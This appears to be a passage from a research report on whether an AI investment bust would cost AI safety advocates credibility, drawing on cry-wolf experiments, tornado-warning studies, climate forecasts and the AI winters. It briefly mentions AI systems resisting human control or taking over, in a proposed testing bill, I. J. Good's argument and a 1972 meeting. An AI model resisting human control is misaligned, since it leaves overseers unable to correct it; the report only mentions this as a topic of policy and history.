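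Remmelt was so serious about the prospect that he bet on it. In Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he staked $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 that a crash would come by the end of 2026. For him to win, at least two of these had to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
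- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Both AI companies have grown enormously since then, so he has almost certainly lost. The conditions also show that he had a deep crash in mind, since falling share prices do not count towards them, even falls as large as those of autumn 2026. A company that loses half its value can still pay its lobbyists if its customers keep paying, so a mild bust might bring advocates the ridicule he predicts without the political opening.

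### Would advocates deserve it?

Leicht and Remmelt mostly treat lost credibility as something that happens to advocates, but some critics within effective altruism, which funds much of the work on AI safety, think advocates would deserve to lose some. These critics hope a bust would prompt soul-searching like that after FTX collapsed in 2022, when the movement learned that one of its largest donors had run a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange. Optimism about what AI can do has attracted investors and persuaded many effective altruists that AGI is imminent. The critics argue that if investors turn out to be wrong, effective altruists should re-examine the evidence from the beginning.

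The critics worry that advocates would avoid doing this. Advocates might explain the failure away, for example by claiming that companies held their models back for safety reasons, or keep postponing the predicted date of AGI by a year without asking why they had to.

A defender of short timelines can reply that investors never priced in AGI. Most are betting on better office software and customer service, so their losses are weak evidence about AGI either way. Critics can reasonably answer that failing at an easy task is evidence against succeeding soon at a hard one. A computer that cannot play chess is not about to match people at everything, though one that plays well may still be decades away. Likewise, if AI can't do ordinary office work well enough for anyone to pay for it, AGI is probably not close.

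A bust would cost safety advocates influence only if it happened because AI products disappointed customers, not because companies had borrowed too much. If AI progress plateaued, advocates who had told officials to expect AGI within a few years would owe them an explanation. Critics accept, however, that a careful review might leave the safety movement's priorities roughly unchanged.

Advocates can also lose political influence by publicly reconsidering their forecasts. Leicht notes that when they hedge, sceptics quote the hedging as further evidence that the bubble is about to burst. Advocates may therefore seem to be preparing excuses if they reconsider before a bust, or to have been proved wrong if they do so afterwards.

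### Belief in the danger and appetite for regulation

Leicht and Remmelt disagree less than they seem to. Leicht is mainly concerned with whether officials believe what experts tell them about advanced AI, and Remmelt with whether the public and politicians are willing to restrict AI companies. A bust could both lower belief in the danger and raise support for regulation.

Suppose 25 of 100 legislators believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and 20 of them would vote for strict new rules on AI companies. Of the other 75, 20 would vote for the same rules because of jobs, electricity bills or dislike of monopolies. The rules get 40 votes and fail. After a bust, only 15 legislators still believe in the danger, and 12 of them back the rules. But 45 of the other 85, angry about lost pensions, now back them too. The rules pass with 57 votes, even though there are fewer believers. A bill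 that only believers support, such as one making companies test whether their models would resist human control, would drop from 20 votes to 12.

Advocates' gains therefore depend on the bill. A limit on computing power would slow developers down whatever legislators' reasons for passing it, and strict liability for harm might too. Some campaigners expect a crash to make rules against AGI harder to pass, and openly hope to win computing limits, worker protections and bans on data scraping instead. It would be harder to pass rules on the internal use of powerful models, which Leicht thinks officials already overlook. Few voters see this use, so a legislator who doubts that the models are dangerous has little reason to regulate it.

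Some American politicians already support regulation for reasons that don't depend on fear of catastrophe. In October 2026 Greg Casar, Maxine Waters and eleven other Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies. They want failed companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, executives to return ill-gotten gains, and the government to help workers and protect pensions, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). They also want reforms to prevent future bubbles, including more transparency and accountability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, endorsed the resolution, as did a teachers' union and groups that want tighter control of finance and monopolies.

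A legislator could support every one of these demands without believing that AI is dangerous, so the resolution is at best a modest gain for safety advocates. Thirteen of 435 members supported it, and its reforms are meant to prevent financial speculation. Congress tightened accounting and banking rules after earlier crashes, and it could respond to an AI bust the same way without changing how companies train or test their models.

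Remmelt's coalition would also have to hold together, and Shakeel Hashim thinks the foundations of such an alliance look shaky. His *AI populism's safety problem* reports that safety advocates were at odds with progressives in primary elections in North Carolina and California, because those progressives gave little weight to the risk of extinction. Hashim still thinks populism may be the only way to get that risk considered, since the hope of strong rules designed by experts is "optimistic, if not naive". If he is right, Leicht is afraid of losing something that advocates don't have.

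### Who would react, and to what

The likely reactions differ between audiences and between the two kinds of bust. The table applies the arguments above to each case.

| Audience | Financing bust | Capability plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Doubt advisers who cited investment, but can see that models are still improving | Doubt advisers who forecast AGI soon, with good reason |
| Legislators | More support for rules on companies, less interest in catastrophe | Similar anger if investors lose money, and AGI slips down the agenda |
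| Public | Notices losses and layoffs, but still meets better AI | Notices that AI has stopped improving, and finds the overhype claim easy to believe |
| Donors | Have less money while the danger is nearly as close | Have less money if shares fall, but more time |

Officials are probably the easiest group to win back after a financing bust, because some have staff who can test models. Most voters and legislators have to rely on what they read, and Remmelt may be right that newspapers would be hostile.

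Some AI safety donors hold shares in AI companies, partly on the theory that they will be richest when AI is advancing fastest and their money is most needed. This strategy makes sense if shares fall because progress has slowed. But in a financing bust, donors would lose money while progress continued, and safety groups might have to lay people off just when officials were questioning whether to listen to them.

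A severe bust could also push AI off the agenda for reasons unrelated to credibility. Baker calculates that a loss of $30 trillion to $40 trillion in share values would reduce consumer spending by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion a year, on top of the lost investment in data centres. His proposed remedies begin with public spending on education, health care and childcare. Legislators dealing with a slump of that size might have little time for a bill on AI testing, even if they thought it was good.

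After a bust, Leicht would look right if officials stopped consulting safety advocates, or dropped planned safety rules, citing the market, while tests showed that models were still improving. For Remmelt to be right, AI companies would have to spend less on lobbying and then lose votes they had previously won, with much of the opposition coming from people who had never worried about AGI. The critics within effective altruism would have the stronger case if a long plateau followed the bust and forecasters repeatedly had to push back their dates for AGI. Knight Lee would be right that only investors would mind if polls and votes barely changed.

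## Experiments and field studies on false alarms

Leicht and Remmelt both expect safety advocates to lose credibility after a bust. Their prediction assumes a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Most of the evidence on this effect comes from weather forecasting, because forecasters warn often and everyone soon finds out whether they were right. The founding text on the effect is a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he threatened people with painful shocks, then cancelled them, and found that every false alarm made the warnings less believable. Later experiments have also found the effect, though it is often small, and studies of real tornado warnings have produced conflicting evidence on whether it exists.

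### How false alarms affect decisions

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 simulated winter nights. Before each decision, a computer showed the student a forecast of the overnight low and a program's advice on whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 in play money. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, in which case the student lost $5,000. After each decision, the student learned the actual temperature. Students who finished with enough play money won a few real dollars.

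At a 20% chance of freezing, the expected loss from bare roads is 0.20 × $5,000 = $1,000, which is what salt costs. The best policy is therefore to salt whenever the chance is 20% or more, even though most such nights will stay above freezing. The researchers gave different groups programs with different thresholds. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), reports how each program performed over the 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. The last column is calculated from the others.

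| Program advises salt from | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% chance | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% chance | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by the event. Even for the program with the best possible threshold, this ratio was almost two-thirds.

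Students trusted the program more when it gave fewer false alarms. On a six-point scale, average trust rose from 2.33 at the highest false-alarm ratio to 2.76 at the lowest. But the students with the fewest false alarms did not follow the advice more. They made much the same choices as students who had received no advice, perhaps because their program had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students with the most false alarms made the worst decisions.

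Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modelled how forecasters might gain by considering public compliance when they choose a warning threshold. When LeClerc and Joslyn compared the 20% and 30% thresholds, they found no significant difference in trust, compliance or decision quality. But the comparison was a weak test, because it involved only 73 students and the two false-alarm ratios were just four percentage points apart. An 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, requires nearly 400 people in each group. Average trust did rise, from 2.42 to 2.69, so the experiment may have missed a real but modest benefit.

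Adding a probability to the forecast helped more. Some students saw the chance of freezing, such as 20%, along with the program's advice. At the best threshold, these students followed the advice more often than students who saw no probability, and their average expected cost was $991 a night, compared with about $1,050. A perfect player would have paid $920. Their trust was also higher, at 2.83 compared with 2.42, though the difference did not reach the usual standard of statistical significance. LeClerc suggests that people who see a probability may find a forecast less wrong when the event does not happen, and may think the forecaster more forthright.

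Probabilities also had a drawback. In an earlier version of the game, salting paid off when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because they thought the risk was too small to justify spending $1,000. Students who received both the probability and the advice made this mistake about as often as those who saw only a temperature, and did better overall.

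Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) ran a larger experiment to measure how much a history of false alarms matters, reported in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*. They recruited 2,000 people in Britain to play through ten imaginary seasons. Each season, a player started with 500 points, worth £5, and read the chance of extreme weather, which would destroy all the points. She then named the most she would pay for protection. At the end, a computer picked one season and a random price, and she bought protection if the price was no higher than her offer. This gave her a reason to name the amount she thought protection was worth.

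For nine seasons, one group of players received accurate forecasts, another received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and a third received forecasts that often understated it. About 58% of the warnings in the exaggerated group were false, compared with 25% in the accurate group. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast. Among players warned that season, those used to accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and those used to exaggerated ones offered 305. More than doubling the false-alarm ratio therefore reduced offers by about 8%.

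This small effect did not seem to fade. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offers about as much as false alarms in seasons seven to nine, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. Players still responded to the stated probabilities, which affected their offers more than past false alarms did. Players whose forecasts had often missed extreme seasons offered more for protection than the accurate group, whether or not they received a warning.

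False alarms in a game can also reduce trust in real forecasts. In *Weathering Climate Change*, an experiment with farmers, those who received false alarms played worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real weather forecast service.

### Changing a forecast and getting it wrong

Forecasters often hesitate to change a forecast because they fear people will trust them less. In October 2016, forecasters predicted destructive winds in western Washington State for a Saturday. By late Friday the danger was receding, but they did not immediately say so. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country accused them of gross exaggeration. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) uses this case to introduce three experiments on whether changing a forecast reduces trust more than getting it wrong.

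In their task, a student advises schools on whether to close for snow. On Monday's screen, she reads a snowfall forecast for Wednesday, such as four inches. She enters her own estimate and rates her trust in the forecast. Tuesday's screen shows a second forecast, which may still be four inches or may now be six. She then advises the school to close or stay open. She loses 2 of her 120 points if she closes the school, and 6 if she keeps it open and six inches or more fall. A final screen shows how much snow fell, and she rates her trust again. She does this for 24 weeks, with a different school district each week.

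The analysis of the first experiment covered 363 students. On a six-point scale, their trust averaged 3.35 when Tuesday's forecast proved right and 2.93 when it proved wrong. It averaged 3.21 when the forecast had stayed the same since Monday and 3.07 when it had changed. Getting the forecast wrong had an effect of 0.79 and changing it an effect of only 0.24, measured as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary.

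That comparison exaggerates the difference. Every wrong forecast in the main trials fell on the wrong side of the six-inch line, where it could mislead the student into a bad decision, but only half of the changes crossed that line. The third experiment, with 158 students, removed this imbalance, and the effects were then 0.79 for errors and 0.61 for changes. Burgeno and Joslyn base their conclusion mainly on this experiment. Students in the first experiment clearly trusted a forecast that had changed and proved right more than one that had stayed the same and proved wrong, but in the third experiment the difference was not significant. Changing a forecast therefore loses some trust, but forecasters gain nothing by keeping one they no longer believe.

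The students also responded sensibly when forecasts changed. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimates by 0.83 inches, compared with 0.11 inches for an extra inch in Monday's. In the second, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, students closed the schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% of the time if it had not. They apparently took the change as a sign of uncertainty and became more careful. Burgeno and Joslyn caution that people may be less tolerant of changes in advice than of changes in numbers.

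### Real tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. If the cry-wolf effect is strong, people should respond less to warnings in areas where a larger share of them are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%, with other factors held constant. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. They inferred these effects from casualties and did not observe whether anyone took shelter.

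*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports 804 telephone interviews about what people did in response to 17 weather events. The interviews took place between 2008 and 2010, within a month of each event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. In the statistical model, a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18% (a log-odds coefficient of −0.020 per point) and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

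Yet the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 (never) to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although the true ratio was above 50% in most areas. In the full models, contrary to simple cry-wolf reasoning, the county's actual ratio did not predict people's impression of it, and their impression did not predict action.

It is hard to see how people could react to a ratio they do not notice. They may copy neighbours and local broadcasters who have gradually become casual about warnings. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter, in which case false alarms are not the cause. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about their result. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and people over 65 made up 31% of the sample, compared with 13% of the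 population in those counties.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio predicted neither what residents believed about false alarms nor whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously.

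### Why the findings clash

The studies measured different things. A person who goes outside to look at the sky before running to the basement can truthfully report in a survey that she took shelter, but the delay may still get her killed. False alarms could therefore raise the death toll without greatly changing the number of people who report sheltering. Collienne Becker, who lives below a dam in Carnation, Washington, told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again, she would wait to find out whether it was real.

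Field studies also have trouble isolating the effect of false alarms. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out that places with different records of false alarms are likely to differ in income, background risk and attitudes to danger, all of which affect how people respond. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning false alarms themselves. But they tell participants the outcome after every round, whereas the National Weather Service has no regular way of telling the public that a warning was false. People may therefore learn less from false alarms in ordinary life than they do in laboratory experiments.

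Small samples can hide a small effect, but Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people, so sample size does not easily explain their result. It is evidence against a strong effect, at least in the Southeast, where many residents know tornadoes well. Studies of drivers also have mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator experiments in which false alarms made drivers less likely to obey collision warnings, and others in which drivers obeyed about equally regardless of the false alarm rate.

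People also mean different things by a false alarm. Of those Trainor and colleagues interviewed, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning issued without good cause. Some in the second group spoke of being lied to. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. The same failed warning could badly damage the second group's trust without affecting the first group's.

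Carnation had eight false alarms in four years. The first was in July 2020, when a crew accidentally set off the siren and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Residents jammed the roads trying to escape. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded, and told Nautilus that nobody else came. Yet the director of the local senior centre said the experience had left the centre better prepared. People in Hawaii were similarly divided after officials mistakenly announced an incoming ballistic missile in 2018. At least one said he could never trust the emergency agency again, while others said they would prepare better for the next alert.

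False alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive to later warnings, but rarely make them stop responding altogether. The evidence from controlled experiments that this effect exists is stronger than the evidence from field studies of how large it is.

### What carries over to AI

Tornado warnings repeat, resolve within hours and come from one trusted agency. Forecasts about advanced AI do none of these things.

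People can learn from the record of weather warnings because the warnings repeat, whereas an AI bust would happen once and give them less to learn from. That is only partly reassuring, because people can stop heeding warnings after very few failures. LeClerc reports that students in an early version of the road-salting game followed the program's advice for an average of three nights before giving up on it.

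Unlike a snow forecast, a warning of an AI catastrophe has no set date by which it can be judged right or wrong. The closest equivalent to a false alarm is a forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year, once that year has passed without AGI. None of these experiments tested whether people would also count a different event, such as a market crash, as a false alarm.

People also hear about AI from company executives, academics and campaigners, who do not agree with one another. The farmers carried their distrust from a game to a real forecasting service, which suggests that people do not always keep sources apart. Safety advocates could therefore lose trust when an executive's sales forecast fails, although a careful listener could blame the executive alone.

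Lim told Nautilus that responses to tornado warnings may be a poor guide to responses to an unprecedented dam failure. The same doubt applies to warnings about AI, because people in tornado country know that tornadoes happen, whereas nobody has seen a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Volcanoes are a somewhat closer comparison, since a town may go generations without an eruption. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later judged the evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976–77 to have been justified, although the feared eruption never came. Failures to warn before the eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk, like a fire-danger rating, rather than a prediction that an eruption will happen.

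That suggestion fits the finding that probabilities help. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to nuclear war and AI. It argues that a warning of a 5% chance is not wrong just because the disaster doesn't happen. If someone correctly gives ten independent dangers a 5% chance each, there is a 60% chance that none happens. And if a disaster would cost 100 times as much as preventing it, acting on a 1% chance is worthwhile, even though 99 out of 100 such warnings will be false alarms.

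A listener cannot easily tell a good 5% warning from a bad one. But over 60 nights, a student can see whether the program's probabilities are useful. In Burgeno and Joslyn's first experiment, half the students also saw probabilities of heavy snow, ranging from 30% to 60%. These did not protect trust, perhaps because heavy snow fell on half the occasions regardless of the stated chance. As Narayanan and Kapoor object, AI catastrophe has no past cases to count, so stating a probability may help advocates less than it helped the road-salting program.

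A legislator who hears that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may do nothing, like the students who saw a 20% chance of ice and chose not to salt the roads. LeClerc's results suggest giving a recommended action along with the number. However, the students could look up the costs of salt and of an icy road, whereas people disagree about the costs of both AI regulation and an AI catastrophe.

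The snow experiments also suggest that AI forecasters should change their timelines when the evidence changes, as several have done. But students saw the new snow forecast a day before the outcome, when it could still improve their decision. A forecaster who waits until the end of 2027 to move the predicted date of AGI from 2027 to 2032 is also admitting an error, and may lose trust for both the change and the error. Forecasters who change the date earlier can avoid some of that loss, particularly if the precautions they recommend stay the same.

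## Past catastrophe forecasts and past technology busts

Students can lose trust in a road-salting program over sixty simulated nights, but public arguments about catastrophe go on for decades. The argument about climate change is one of the longest documented. Scientists, campaigners and politicians have predicted dates for environmental disaster since about 1970, and many of those dates have passed. Pollsters have asked Americans about global warming since 1989. Past technology busts include two slumps in AI research in the twentieth century and the collapse of internet companies, which lost most of their market value after March 2000.

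### Climate deadlines that passed

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck studied how people make and spread forecasts of climate catastrophe. Their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), counts 79 such predictions since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 (61%) had passed uneventfully. About 43% of the 79 did not mention uncertainty. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had been predicting environmental collapse since 1970 with what he called near certainty. Then-Prince Charles replaced expired deadlines with new ones.

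The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years ahead. The summary concludes that the apocalypse is always about 20 years out, which is true of the average but not of many individual forecasts. At least 37 of the expired forecasts must date from after 2000, so their horizons were 20 years or less. The rest of the later group must have had longer horizons to bring the average up to 21.

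Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure", because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Every expired extinction forecast will therefore have been wrong, whether the danger was negligible or people were lucky. The same problem affects forecasts of human extinction from AI, but not forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because people could be around to see those come true.

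Many climate disasters would leave survivors who could confirm that the forecaster was right, so failed forecasts count against the people who made them. How much they count depends on how confident the forecasters were. If 48 independent forecasts of survivable disasters each had a 5% chance of coming true, all 48 would fail about 9% of the time. If each had a 1% chance, all 48 would fail about 62% of the time. The record is therefore strong evidence against Ehrlich's near certainty but hardly any evidence against a 1% risk.

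A forecast can also fail to come true because people heeded it. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so a forecast of what would happen without restrictions would now look like a false alarm.

### Whether the public stopped worrying

Fischbeck compares the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf, and says that after seeing many forecasts fail he might not take the next one seriously. This concern is reasonable, but the loss of trust is an inference, because he and Rode measured how visible the forecasts were online, not what people thought of them.

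Gallup has long used polls to track how many Americans worry "a great deal" about global warming. Jones and Saad (2014), in *Gallup Poll Social Series*, give the results up to 2014, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* extends them to March 2026.

| Year | 1989 | 1997 | 2000 | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 | 2017 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry a great deal | 35% | 24% | 40% | 26% | 41% | 25% | 45% | 46% | 44% |

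These figures swing up and down, and the three most recent in the table are the highest. If expired forecasts steadily wore down concern, the figures should drift downwards as those forecasts accumulate. In 2026, 32% of Americans thought the news generally exaggerated global warming, down from 41% a year earlier, while a record 44% thought the news underestimated it. George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found that 66% were at least somewhat worried, matching the share who told Gallup they worried at least a fair amount.

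The fall from 41% in 2007 to 25% in 2011 could reflect a cry-wolf effect. Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group sceptical of climate science, made that argument in the institute's *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals*: "Global warming alarmists have turned off the public by hyping their claims." He also wrongly thought the issue was on a long slide into irrelevance.

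The 2008 recession is another possible cause. Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes towards anthropogenic climate change*, found that local unemployment and a sense of economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny climate change. Researchers who interviewed the same thousand or so Americans in 2008 and 2011 found little sign of this effect and thought cues from politicians mattered more. If Benegal is right, an AI bust that caused a recession could make people less concerned about AI even if they trusted forecasts as much as before.

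Politics clearly has a large effect on how much people worry. Between 2009–2016 and the years since 2017, Gallup found that the share worrying a great deal rose from 49% to 69% among Democrats and from 29% to 45% among independents. Among Republicans it fell from 15% to 11%, and this year it was 6%. Seventy-one percent of Republicans think the news exaggerates the problem. Failed forecasts may have helped harden that opinion, but so may party loyalty. The polls cannot separate the two or show how worried people would have been without the forecasts.

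People can worry about the climate without trusting the scientists who study it. *Trust in Scientists*, by the Political Psychology Research Group at Stanford University, reports that 72% of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2006 and 74% did in 2020. Two scandals occurred between those years. In 2009 hackers released more than a thousand emails from climate researchers, an incident known as Climategate. Critics also found errors in a report by the UN's climate panel, including a prediction that the Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035, which was far too early. In a June 2010 survey by the Stanford group, only about a third of Americans remembered hearing of Climategate, and 71% of those remembered no details. Only 9% of Americans said it showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

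Many people apparently don't notice when experts are wrong, like the residents of tornado country who did not know how common false alarms were. An AI bust would be harder to miss because it would affect people's pensions. Trust in environmental scientists has slipped more recently, to 67% in 2024, according to The Japan Times' *Geoengineering can save the planet* (2024), but the years since 2020 also included a pandemic and bitter arguments about scientific advice.

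A deadline may also help to win policies before it expires. In 2018 the UN panel reported that the world had until roughly 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, and a Guardian headline presented this as 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. An essay in Asterisk calls the headline an obvious misrepresentation, because diplomats had chosen the 1.5°C target and harm does not jump suddenly just beyond it. But the essay concedes that the campaign built on the target arguably worked, since President Biden adopted the target and his administration passed large climate investments. The Trump administration began reversing Biden's climate policies well before 2030, so they were not reversed because the deadline had passed.

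### Which kinds of uncertainty people trust

Forecasters who admit uncertainty may get less attention, though not necessarily less trust. Rode and Fischbeck found that 81% of the scientists' forecasts mentioned uncertainty, compared with less than half of other people's, and that forecasts that didn't mention it were easier to find online.

Howe, MacInnis and colleagues tested trust directly in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019). According to *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility* (De Witte, 2019), 1,174 American adults read that scientists expected the sea to rise about 4 feet over the next century. Some read only that estimate, others also read a worst case, and a third group read both a best case of 1 foot and a worst case of 7 feet. Half of the participants then read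 that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways.

Giving both the best and the worst case raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, compared with the single estimate. Giving only the worst case did not raise it. In Howe's own account, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, people who read the full range also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem. But Giesbrecht notes in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* that the storm-surge statement made a difference only when it followed the full range. In that case, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than with the single estimate alone.

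The experiment tested six versions of the message, so each group had fewer than 200 people if the groups were about equal in size. A 4.9-point gap between groups that small could easily be due to chance. The 12.8-point difference between the full-range messages with and without the storm-surge statement is better evidence that admitting an uncertainty nobody can measure cancels the benefit of giving a range.

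A probability distribution for AGI resembles the range of sea levels in the experiment, but the AI ranges are much wider. The highest sea level was seven times the lowest, while Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. A listener might take an interval that wide as an admission that nobody knows. The experiment also measured trust before anyone could see how far the sea had risen. A range may also help after the outcome is known, because the outcome is more likely to fall inside a range than to match a single estimate.

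It may also matter who admits the uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of such experiments, describes one in which readers trusted scientists more when they themselves disclosed the limits of their work. In another, trust was lower when half the experts said aluminium was linked to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the link was uncertain. Rode and Fischbeck, by contrast, worry that climate scientists damage their credibility by trying to look unanimous. AI researchers are unlikely to have that problem, since they disagree in public about both the dates and the danger.

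### The AI winters

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was worried that AI researchers were not producing the results they had promised. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that the main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were also asking for expensive American computers. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to review AI research. He submitted a harsh report in 1972, which the council published in 1973. He complained, among other things, that the number of possibilities a program had to search grew so quickly that faster computers hardly helped.

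Lighthill argued that AI was overhyped, and he was right about some of the methods of the time. But Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He was therefore judging what research deserved public money as well as how fast AI was progressing.

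Lighthill wanted money to go to industrial and biomedical uses instead of robots. According to the overview published with Lighthill (1973), *Lighthill 1973 Report*, Britain's loss of confidence in AI lasted almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to Alvey, a large government computing programme. Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher whom Lighthill had criticised most, lost funding and influence. In 1982 Lighthill maintained that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie sidelined.

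The second AI winter began in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a July 1990 Wall Street Journal report that market researchers had once predicted $4 billion in annual AI sales by 1990. Actual sales were no more than hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies made big cutbacks, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, also reduced its spending on AI.

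Some researchers had warned about very capable machines before either AI winter. In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. He thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but safety advocates still use a version of his argument.

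*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes what happened to such concerns as the first AI winter began. In June 1972 Michie and nine other men met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Their readings included Good's paper. Michie asked them whether there was a significant risk of an eventual machine "take-over". They listed dangers that could easily appear on a list written today, including losing control of systems too complex to understand, helping "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. But they called for no action, jointly concluding that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

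A year earlier, Michie had planned a meeting entirely about threats. By the time it took place, he knew that Lighthill's report would soon reduce his funding. The group's report gave benefits about as much space as risks, and Powell thinks the threat to Michie's funding may explain the change. Michie tried to arrange another meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find the money or the participants.

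Powell's account differs somewhat from the loss of credibility that Leicht fears, because it does not include officials dismissing the warnings because AI had disappointed them. The people best placed to give the warnings were busy defending their field, and advertising its dangers would not have helped them. Safety researchers who work at AI companies could face the same pressure in a bust. Funding was only one cause. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought it was too early to speculate and expected AI itself to help people choose better policies.

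Other warnings did not depend on rapid progress. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published in 1976 during Britain's AI winter, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand certain human decisions to computers, however capable the computers became. The slump therefore did not refute his argument, though leading AI researchers attacked the book.

The AI winters are weak evidence about the effects of a bust today. In the 1970s the danger of advanced AI was mostly a topic for a few researchers. No large movement depended on it, few voters had heard of it, and no legislature was considering laws about it, so the people warning about it had little political capital to lose. Good's argument survived, but a small group of writers and researchers only began to organise around it in about 2000.

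### The dot-com crash and warnings about the internet

The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the crash ruined Pets.com and many day traders, and that the internet flourished only afterwards. It also cites a study in which 37 of 51 major innovations of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries led to bubbles. A bubble is therefore poor evidence that a technology is useless.

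Warnings about the internet survived too, at least when they concerned harms that people could see. In December 2000, with the dot-com crash well under way, Congress required schools and libraries that received certain federal funds to block obscene images. California passed a law in 2002 that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their data. Congress passed a law against deceptive junk email in 2003. The fall in internet share prices had given nobody a reason to think that spam had gone away.

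A broader privacy law stalled. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a general online privacy law, but in October 2001 its new chairman said it was too soon for one. The dot-com crash may have made legislators more reluctant to burden a struggling industry. But a new president had also changed the commission's leadership, and the attacks of 11 September had turned Congress's attention towards surveillance. Nobody can tell from this one case how much the crash contributed.

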